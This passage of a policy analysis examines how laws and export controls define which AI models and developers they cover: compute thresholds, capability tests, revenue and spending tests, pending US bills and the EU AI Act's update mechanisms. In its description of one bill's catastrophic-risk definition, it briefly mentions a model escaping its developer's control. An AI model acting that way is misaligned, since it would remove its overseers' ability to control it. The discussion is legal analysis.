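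BIS's explanation gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵ instead. The difference would have mattered to a company that took a published model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trained it further with 2.2 × 10²⁵, because the total, 1.12 × 10²⁶, is over the main threshold. The entry is the binding text, so the company should have been free to export the result, but a cautious lawyer would have asked BIS first.

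The allowance could also have become very large. If *N* had reached 4 × 10²⁶, a company could have added a quarter of that, 10²⁶ operations, to a published model, kept the improved weights private and exported them without a licence. The control had originally used that amount of training to identify dangerous models. Developers can now make large gains with later training, and the clause took no account of how much the extra operations improved the model.

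### A control that BIS never enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The chip industry and some American allies had strongly opposed the rule. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, several prominent technology companies complained that the rule held back American business without dealing with the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

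These complaints were mainly about chips, because the rule limited how many chips most countries could buy. They are weak evidence about the control on model weights. That control would have affected only a handful of developers, because no model was known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when BIS issued the rule.

Repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to rescind parts of the framework for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the May 2025 announcement was not a final action, and the Commerce Department accepted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Pillsbury warned companies that the government might still bring cases over exports made in the meantime, since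 it has five years to do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091. The Bureau noted that the rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows whether officials could have calculated *N* well enough to use it.

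### A control that named a method

Unlike the control on weights, an earlier American control depended on how a model was designed. In January 2020, BIS began to require a licence to export certain software for analysing geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, to every country except Canada. The law firm White & Case, in *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First Emerging Technology Control* (2020), treated the rule as the first result of a government effort to identify emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), doubted that the rule was directly connected to that effort.

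The Federal Register's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software "specially designed" for "training a Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of measured points in space). A convolutional network passes small filters across an image to detect simple patterns such as edges, then combines these into larger shapes. In 2020, this was a standard way to recognise objects in images.

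The software also had to do all of the following:

1. Let a user pick out examples of an object on the screen, along with examples of other things.
2. Adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train a deep convolutional network on both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its "rotational pattern".

An analyst looking for missile launchers, for example, would draw boxes around a few dozen launchers and a few dozen lorries in photographs. The program would rotate the images so that the launchers all faced the same way, train a network to tell them from lorries, and then search new photographs for launchers.

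A software company could check its product against this list in an afternoon. But a developer could avoid the rule by changing any one item. It could replace the convolutional network with a transformer, which is the design behind most language models and can also analyse images. It could leave the launchers in its training images facing in all directions and use more images. Or it could sell the finished detector without the training tools, so that the buyer gets a program that finds launchers but has none of the first three features.

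Now suppose that an analyst uploads a photograph to a general-purpose model and asks it to mark every missile launcher. Nobody has picked out examples, adjusted them or trained a network for this task, and the developer designed the model for customers who mostly want help with writing and programming. The model meets no part of the definition. If it finds the launchers as reliably as the specialised program did, the control is still as easy to apply as it was in 2020 but no longer restricts the ability that BIS was worried about.

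The definition was also too broad. A program that helps farmers count olive trees from the air could have all four features and would have needed the same licence as one made for finding launchers.

### Naming the function instead

A rule could instead name what the software does. The table compares the 2020 definition with two possible replacements, one covering software specially designed to find objects in geospatial images and the other covering any software that can do so.

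| Product | 2020 definition | "Specially designed to find objects" | "Able to find objects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program with all four features | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same program, for counting olive trees | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same program with a transformer | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Finished detector without training tools | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
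| General-purpose model that reads images | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Both replacements still apply when methods change. But the first still misses the general-purpose model, and the second covers it only by requiring a licence for a chatbot because of one of the thousands of things it can do. As more abilities end up in the same few models, a rule that names almost any function will either miss those models or cover all of them. A definition based on function therefore lasts longer than one based on method, but it covers more than its drafters intended, and increasingly so as models improve.

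An expiry date is a good answer to the olive-tree problem, because it stops an outdated rule from burdening harmless products for decades. The 2020 control was in a series of entries that expire after a year unless BIS extends them. This gives the government time to seek an international control, in this case through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules. Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reports that BIS extended the control to January 2022. An expiry date does not help with the transformer or the general-purpose model, which the rule would not cover even while it was in force.

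### Defining forbidden research

MIRI's proposed international agreement faces a harder version of this problem because it would restrict research as well as products. Barnett describes a restriction on research that makes training more efficient. It defines the restricted research by its effect, so it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

A rule on training research also covers much work that has little to do with building dangerous AI. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a mathematician who found a faster way to multiply them would make training more efficient. A biologist who got a small protein model to learn from half as much data would do the same if the technique also worked for language models. DeepSeek's method for shrinking the key-value cache reduces the memory needed to run a model, but a developer can use the freed memory to generate more attempts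 during reinforcement learning, so the method might or might not count as research on training.

A treaty could instead list forbidden subjects, such as new training algorithms for language models. Researchers would then know which research was banned, and the mathematician and the biologist could continue their work. But the discovery most likely to make the treaty ineffective is a method unlike the current ones, and a list written today would probably omit it.

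Barnett's proposal to interview the few researchers able to do this work partly avoids the choice by starting with people. An interviewer can recognise a worrying project that no list covers, and can leave alone the researchers who count olive trees. But researchers would depend on an official's judgement, and would be less certain about what they may study than if they had a list. The official would often have to guess, because people usually find out whether an idea makes training more efficient by trying it.

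## Defining by capability or by company

A definition can cover models based on what they can do, or companies based on how much they earn or spend, instead of relying on compute or methods. A capability test is tied directly to the danger, while a company test mostly avoids the difficulty of measuring models. Lawmakers have used both, usually alongside a compute threshold.

### Designation in the EU

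The EU AI Act already contains a capability test. Under Article 51(1), a model poses systemic risk if an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP is a shortcut for proving this. The European Commission can also designate a model of any size if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

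- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
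- the number of registered end users

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly. Most of the other criteria concern size or popularity. The annex assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no pass mark, so in Kaplow's terms it is a standard, not a rule. A translation model with 50,000 business customers would have wide reach but little autonomy. A protein model such as ESM3 might have few customers, but the annex's reference to biological sequences would strengthen the case for designating it.

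The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Caputo still treats 10²⁵ FLOP as the cutoff that matters in practice, which is plausible because officials must make a separate case for each designation.

### Why capability is hard to write into law

A capability test can treat two models of the same size differently. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. A compute threshold would treat the two versions alike, because leaving out a small part of the data hardly changes training compute.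 The reduction was modest compared with the gain over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot has also published the weights, so others could train the model on the missing material.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 shows how hard it is to use capability as a legal test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could not tell from this what level of performance counted. The order told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions and set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats the capability description and the threshold as complementary definitions, but a developer could use only the threshold to determine whether it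 had to report.

An early version of California's SB 1047 tried to combine a computing threshold with a capability test. It covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks. This would have kept the capability threshold fixed as training became more efficient. But the bill did not name the benchmarks, and later versions replaced this test with one based on training cost.

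Naming the benchmark would not have been enough, because a model's score also depends on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A law covering models that score at least 75 per cent with the standard setup would include Fable and leave out Astra, despite Astra's 100 per cent with the adapted setup.

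A standard test setup makes results comparable and lets other laboratories repeat them. But an attacker will use whatever setup works best, so a safety regulator needs to know the model's best score, and testers can never be sure they have found it. The developer knows the model best but has the least reason to search hard for that score if a high one would bring new duties.

A usable definition would therefore have to specify the version of the test, the tools, the number of attempts and the inference budget, because models often score higher when they run for longer. These details would soon go out of date. When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). A law that set a pass mark of 75 per cent that spring would have covered no models, and by the autumn legislators would have been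 arguing about which test setup should count.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and tests meant to measure it can do so only indirectly. An evaluator can't ask a model to help build a real biological weapon and see whether the weapon works, so evaluators use exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks or simulated computer networks. These proxies are closer to the danger than a count of FLOP is.

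A rule based on capability also needs someone to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for assessment before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the government could test faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. CAISI could handle test setups and budgets better than Congress, but it would still have to choose between comparable scores and best scores.

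### Deciding before training begins

A developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, so regulators can't use test results to decide whether training may start. They could use forecasts instead, but developers can predict a model's average error much better than they can predict when it will acquire a particular skill.

Rules could also require developers to test a model at intervals during training, for example after each tenth of the planned compute, and to stop the run if the model reached a forbidden level of capability. This would work better than a forecast. But by the time a test detected the capability, the weights would already exist and somebody could steal them. The model might also gain the capability only during reinforcement learning, after passing every test in pre-training.

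The law could also require a developer to get permission before training a larger model if its current one nearly meets the definition of dangerous. This approach uses existing evidence, but it doesn't work for a new company with no earlier model. Whichever method a government chose, it would still need to identify the runs large enough to examine, usually by their compute or spending.

### The case for regulating companies

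*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. It argues that rules on uses can burden every hospital or bank that adopts AI, and that rules on models depend on technical features, such as training compute, which become less informative as methods change.

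Much of the danger also comes from what a company does rather than from any one model. A company may guard its model weights badly, or let an unreleased model work on the company's own systems without enough supervision. Rules about security, internal use and whistleblowers apply naturally to a company as a whole. If they apply only to models above a threshold, the company must keep working out which of its models are covered.

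Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using spending on AI research and development to decide which companies are large enough to regulate. Spending appears in a company's accounts before a training run begins, so it avoids the timing problem of capability tests. It also includes the cost of experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so regulators don't have to decide which of these count as training. But the spending needed to build a dangerous model may fall, just as the compute needed may.

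### Revenue and spending

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead use revenue to define "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the revenue test applies only to that category. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is still a frontier developer, but with lighter duties such as reporting serious incidents.

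The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by both revenue and spending. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in costs. The costs include training, security and evaluation, and a company's figures include those of its affiliates.

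The next table applies these tests to five imaginary companies that have each trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The last column shows a simple entity-based rule for comparison.

| Company | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July text | Rule based only on $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with $10 million in revenue a year and $150 million in AI spending over three years | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Not covered |
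| Investor-funded laboratory with no revenue and $4 billion in AI spending | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
| State laboratory with no revenue and $4 billion in AI spending | Lighter duties at most | Lighter duties at most | Covered, if the law applies to it |
| Subsidiary with no revenue and $12 billion in AI spending, whose parent earns $40 billion a year | Large | Very large, if the parent counts as an affiliate | Covered |
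| Oil company with $100 billion in revenue a year and $300 million in AI spending | Large | Lighter duties | Not covered |

**The small firm** could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP because renting the chips cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and the price has since fallen. Its model would be as large as those of much richer companies, but the firm would not have to publish a safety framework. With better methods, it might build an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then none of these American rules would cover it. The EU's rules would, because their threshold is lower and doesn't depend on the company's revenue.

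**The investor-funded laboratory** escapes the stricter duties because it sells nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, those duties apply only to a company that passes both the revenue test and the spending test. The revenue test protects a young company from costs it can't pay, but a laboratory that has spent $4 billion on AI can afford a safety framework. A company that keeps its best model for internal use may also need more outside scrutiny than one with millions of customers who would notice its faults. An earlier federal draft was worse because it would have given this laboratory no duties at all. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the draft counted only companies with more than $50 million in revenue as frontier developers.

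A state laboratory may receive billions from a government, but that funding may not count as "revenue". The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it may not cover a laboratory that works only for its own government. California and New York generally can't regulate a federal laboratory without Congress's consent, and American law can do little to control a foreign government's laboratory beyond limiting which chips it can buy. A government would have to use internal orders to control its own laboratories and treaties to control those of other countries.

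A law that places stricter duties on companies with high revenue must also define which affiliates count. If it counted only a subsidiary's own revenue, any large company could avoid those duties by moving its AI work into a separate firm. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but defines them as entities that control one another, or are under common control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a subsidiary held through a holding company but excludes one that the parent owns directly. A court might well assume that Congress meant both. A draft statute by Ball avoids the problem with the words "directly or indirectly".

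Even a well-drafted definition of an affiliate depends on control. Suppose five technology companies each own a fifth of a joint laboratory, and none of them controls it. The laboratory has no revenue, and its owners' revenue doesn't count toward its total, so it has only the lighter duties.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much a company spends on AI. Under California's revenue test, an oil company that has spent less on AI than many start-ups still counts as large because of its oil sales. A test based on AI spending would classify this company more accurately, but spending is easier to dispute because a company must decide how much of what it spends on data centres and salaries is "attributable to" AI development.

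### The federal bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had made by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so a mistake in what the law covers would have more serious consequences than it does under the state laws.

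The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and Trahan later revised it. In the July version, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Very large ones must also hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to keep assessing them.

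Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, described the bill as covering only a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That description fits the bill's stricter duties better than the bill as a whole. A start-up with no revenue becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model of the relevant size, and must then publish a report on each new frontier model it releases. It could also receive an emergency order, since the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days.

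The bill uses capability as a test for emergency orders. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people by helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition would be nearly useless for deciding which companies must register, because each company would have to predict a disaster to know whether it had to. It works better as a ground for an order about one model, since officials can examine that model and must put their finding in writing.

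Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Coverage matters most under this kind of bill, because a company wrongly included couldn't sell its product until an official agreed. A company wrongly included in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would only have to write a report.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes." It refers to frontier models without giving a compute figure, a revenue test or a list of capabilities. That leaves room to adapt, but a developer can't tell from the announcement whether the bill would apply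 to them.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI make companies limit either how fast their models' capabilities grow or the "inputs" they use to develop them, Hashim and colleagues report. Limiting capability growth requires a scale to measure it. If CAISI couldn't agree on one, it could instead limit an input, such as the compute a company uses for research.

### What counts as a much stronger model

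In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait is a good time to test the model's capabilities because the model already exists, but a statute would have to define how much stronger a model must be to trigger the wait.

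A definition based on compute would be simple, such as three times the training compute of the previous model, but it would miss large improvements that came from better data or longer reasoning. Benchmark scores would reflect those improvements, but once a model scores 100 per cent, the benchmark can't show whether its successor is better. Evaluators could also measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. That scale has no upper limit, although tests become expensive to build once the tasks take weeks.

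The size of the step that triggers a wait matters more than the length of the wait. Suppose a developer's models double in strength on the chosen scale every four months, or about 120 days, and the waits do not slow this down. If "much stronger" means twice as strong, waits of 60 to 90 days would take up between half and three-quarters of the developer's time. If it means four times as strong, they would take up between a quarter and three-eighths. Changing the definition from twice to four times as strong could therefore halve the effect of the rule.

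The developer could also improve its models in small steps. If each model is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the fourth is about twice as strong as the starting point (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), yet none is much stronger than the one before it. The rule should therefore compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait. It would also need to define "helps build", because engineers may use a new model for anything from checking a line of code to designing the next training run.

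### Combining the tests

Critics of Anthropic's approach have focused on how widely it would apply. A draft bill written by the company treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The growing number of models above the threshold supports his objection if the threshold stays fixed and is the only test. Adding a spending test would protect small companies without raising the compute threshold.

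What a law covers depends on whether a company must meet every test or only one. Suppose a compute test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, a company test catches 90 per cent, and their misses are unrelated. A law that requires both catches 72 per cent, while one that requires either catches 98 per cent. If each test also wrongly covers 20 per cent of harmless models, the first law covers 4 per cent of them and the second covers 36 per cent. In practice the misses overlap, because a small firm with an efficient model is likely to fall below both thresholds.

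California, New York and the FRONTIER Act apply their stricter duties only when both the model and the company are large. In the EU, a model can qualify through either its training compute or designation. Requiring a large company as well as a large model is reasonable for an annual audit, which a small firm may be unable to afford. It is harder to defend for incident reports, which cost little and matter just as much when the company is small.

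Each measure is most useful at a different time. Before any training run begins, officials can check spending to identify companies that could build a powerful model. They can then use planned compute to see which run deserves attention. Capability tests are best left until there is a model to examine.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, but every part of it depends on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a firm trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and evaluators found that it could help make a biological weapon, the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. A power to designate individual models, like the one in Annex XIII, would fill that gap without imposing duties on every other developer of a model that size.

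## How regulators keep definitions current

A legislature can correct an outdated definition by passing another law, but that often takes a year or more. The table lists six quicker methods that legislatures and agencies use.

| Device | How the definition changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A calculation in the law gives a new value when its inputs change | The repealed limit on model weights, which would have risen with the best open-weight model |
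| Scheduled review | Officials must reconsider the definition by a set date | California's SB 53 |
| Power to amend | An agency changes the definition itself | Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act; BIS's chip limits |
| Guidance | An agency changes its reading of words that stay the same | The European Commission's guidelines on training compute |
| Individual decisions | Officials license or designate one product at a time | US licences for H200 chips |
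| Expiry | The definition lapses unless somebody renews it | The 2020 control on geospatial software |

Most AI rules are too new to show how well these methods work over a decade. American limits on computer exports have a much longer record.

### Export limits on computer speed

In the 1990s, American exporters needed a licence to send fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. The government measured speed as composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it applied one speed limit to military buyers in those countries and another to civilian buyers. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the limits five times.

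| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The military limit rose 95-fold, doubling about every 11 months on average. But the government left it unchanged for almost four years and then made all five increases within 30 months. By then, ordinary business servers were reaching the old limits. Without the increases, licensing officers would have spent much of their time on machines that anyone could buy.

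A 1997 law required the president to send Congress a justification for each increase in the limit and then wait 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. The justification had to cover the availability of similar computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. The limit was doubling every 11 months, so a 180-day wait took up more than half the time between doublings.

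Congress's audit office, GAO, criticised the increases repeatedly. In 1998 it reported that the government had relied on a Stanford University study to set the 1996 limits, though the study had too little evidence for its conclusion that fast computers had become uncontrollable. In 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective. It considered MTOPS an outdated measure, partly because a buyer could link several computers below the limit to get the power of one above it. In 2002 it found that the government's case for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS did not fully cover military uses and their effect on security, which the law required it to do.

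Officials mostly set the limit based on which computers were on the market, which is much easier to find out than what an adversary could do with them. The limit kept up with the technology, but there was little evidence that the computers below it were safe to sell.

In 2006 BIS replaced the measure itself with adjusted peak performance, which counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies a machine's speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, a specialised type found in some supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The limit for countries such as China became 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached that at 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion, so ordinary servers could get much faster before reaching the limit. But AI developers later came to rely on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which this measure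 doesn't count, and BIS needed another measure for AI chips in 2022.

### BIS's chip rules since 2022

BIS has issued most of its AI chip definitions in interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment on them. US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to seek comments first. The next table shows how long each main definition had lasted by early December 2026.

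| Definition | Start | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed combined with link speed | October 2022 | Replaced in November 2023 | 13 months |
| Supercomputer, by speed and volume | October 2022 | In force | 4 years |
| Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density | November 2023 | In force | 3 years |
| Bandwidth density of separate memory stacks | December 2024 | In force | 2 years |
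| Model weights, by training operations | January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | 22 months on paper |
| TPP and memory bandwidth, for case-by-case licensing | January 2026 | In force | Nearly 11 months |
| Combined TPP of rented chips | November 2026 | In force | About 2 weeks |

The government took thirteen months to correct the definition, which is quick for a legal change, but Nvidia had the H800 on sale for nearly seven of them. The limits on TPP and density have lasted almost three times as long, partly because the government has twice changed which chips China could buy without changing the definition of a restricted chip. It restricted the H20 through a notice to Nvidia in April 2025, and in January 2026 it wrote separate conditions for licensing faster chips.

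The risk of stockpiling is a good reason to take comments after issuing a rule that restricts chip sales, because the government can't easily recall chips once they are in China. It is a weaker reason for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, because even if a Chinese company had signed a ten-year lease the week before, its data centre would still need a licence within 90 days.

Operators have to comply with wording that nobody outside the government checked. On 19 November, an operator that was unsure whether to count its Chinese customers together or separately had to choose. It can submit a comment asking BIS to clarify the rule, but until BIS answers, it may be turning away lawful business or breaking the law.

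Fast rulemaking also makes a rule easy to abandon, as the control on model weights shows. In the 18 months before that control was repealed, the regulations contained a detailed definition that had legal force but no practical effect.

### The EU's power to change 10²⁵

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act lets the Commission amend less essential parts of a law, using a power granted by that law. "Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission.

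The article names two kinds of progress that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, restates the limits on this power. Either institution can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the power, but they can't replace the number in a delegated act with their own. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so they would grow by half during a three-month objection period and more than double during a six-month one.

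The Commission has faced plenty of pressure to use its power to change the threshold. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold already, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach the frontier with less compute. The threshold "should be adjusted over time", the spokesperson said, and supplemented with measures of capability. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex in July, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

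In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published a study by Erben and colleagues that recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covered, how much recent models had improved, and how much more efficient training had become. Erben and colleagues preferred that a permanent expert body follow these questions all year, because a committee that meets occasionally may miss a trend.

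One of the six studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining existing benchmarks into a measure of capability, which could help identify the most advanced models directly. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the collection also includes proposals for a series of thresholds and for behavioural tests of whether a changed model counts as new.

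In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex. The criteria for designating models individually were on a list of items to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the Act in July, but they left Article 51 unchanged.

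In early December 2026 the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP, and recent official meetings suggest little urgency about changing it. The European Commission's new panel of independent experts met on 23 November. Its first subjects, listed in the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the compute threshold. Member states' representatives on the AI Board met on 18 November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions a review of technological developments at that meeting but no proposal to change the threshold.

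The Commission has had the power for 28 months without using it. One likely reason is that any change would make one of the threshold's two errors worse. Raising it to 10²⁶ would remove many older models from the list, but also some newer ones that use their training compute much better. It also might not shorten the list enough, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 is already more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to identify. The threshold they recommended may therefore have become too low about a year after they published it.

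The lack of a deadline is probably another reason. The Commission can always say that an update is not yet necessary, and that would be hard to disprove in court.

### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The last definition includes the $500 million revenue test, so the review covers the law's financial threshold as well as its compute threshold. The department must take into account thresholds in federal and international rules and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government.

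The department's recommendations go to the state legislature, which doesn't have to act on them. If legislators accepted a recommendation made at the start of 2027 and passed an ordinary bill that year, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the largest training runs would have grown about fivefold on the current trend. The department would therefore have to recommend a number suited to the year after its report.

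The first review is still a few weeks away, so nobody knows whether this process works. It should at least produce a public document each year that legislators would have to ignore openly if they did nothing. But Erben and colleagues point out that a fixed timetable lets developers plan their training runs around a threshold review and choose what to disclose beforehand. Since a training run typically takes two to six months, a company that expected a higher threshold could often wait for it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range for expected future thresholds, so that developers don't discover halfway through a run that new duties apply.

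### Formulas

When a formula sets a threshold, nobody has to decide when to update it. In the United States, for example, the minimum size at which companies must report a merger to the competition authorities rises and falls each year with gross national product. This works because government statisticians calculate gross national product, and no merging company can influence it much.

AI has no comparable statistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula. The American control on model weights did contain a formula, but it was never used.

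The EU threshold can serve as a test of a formula that follows the general growth of training compute. Suppose lawmakers had agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 and made it rise fivefold a year. After three years it would be

10²⁵ × 5³ = 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is two and a half times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run, so the threshold would cover no model whose compute is publicly known. With threefold annual growth, the threshold would be 2.7 × 10²⁶ and would still cover Grok 4. Either growth rate might have looked reasonable in 2023, but the faster one would have left the law covering almost no models within three years. Somebody with the power to override such a formula therefore has to check it regularly, which brings back much of the delay the formula was meant to avoid.

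### Guidance and its limits

An agency can issue guidance faster than it can change a law, and the change can be just as large. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that when the European Commission consulted on its guidelines in 2025, its working paper suggested 10²² FLOP as a rough threshold for general-purpose models. Within months, the final version, published on 18 July, raised the threshold tenfold to 10²³ without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, and another 126 that might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

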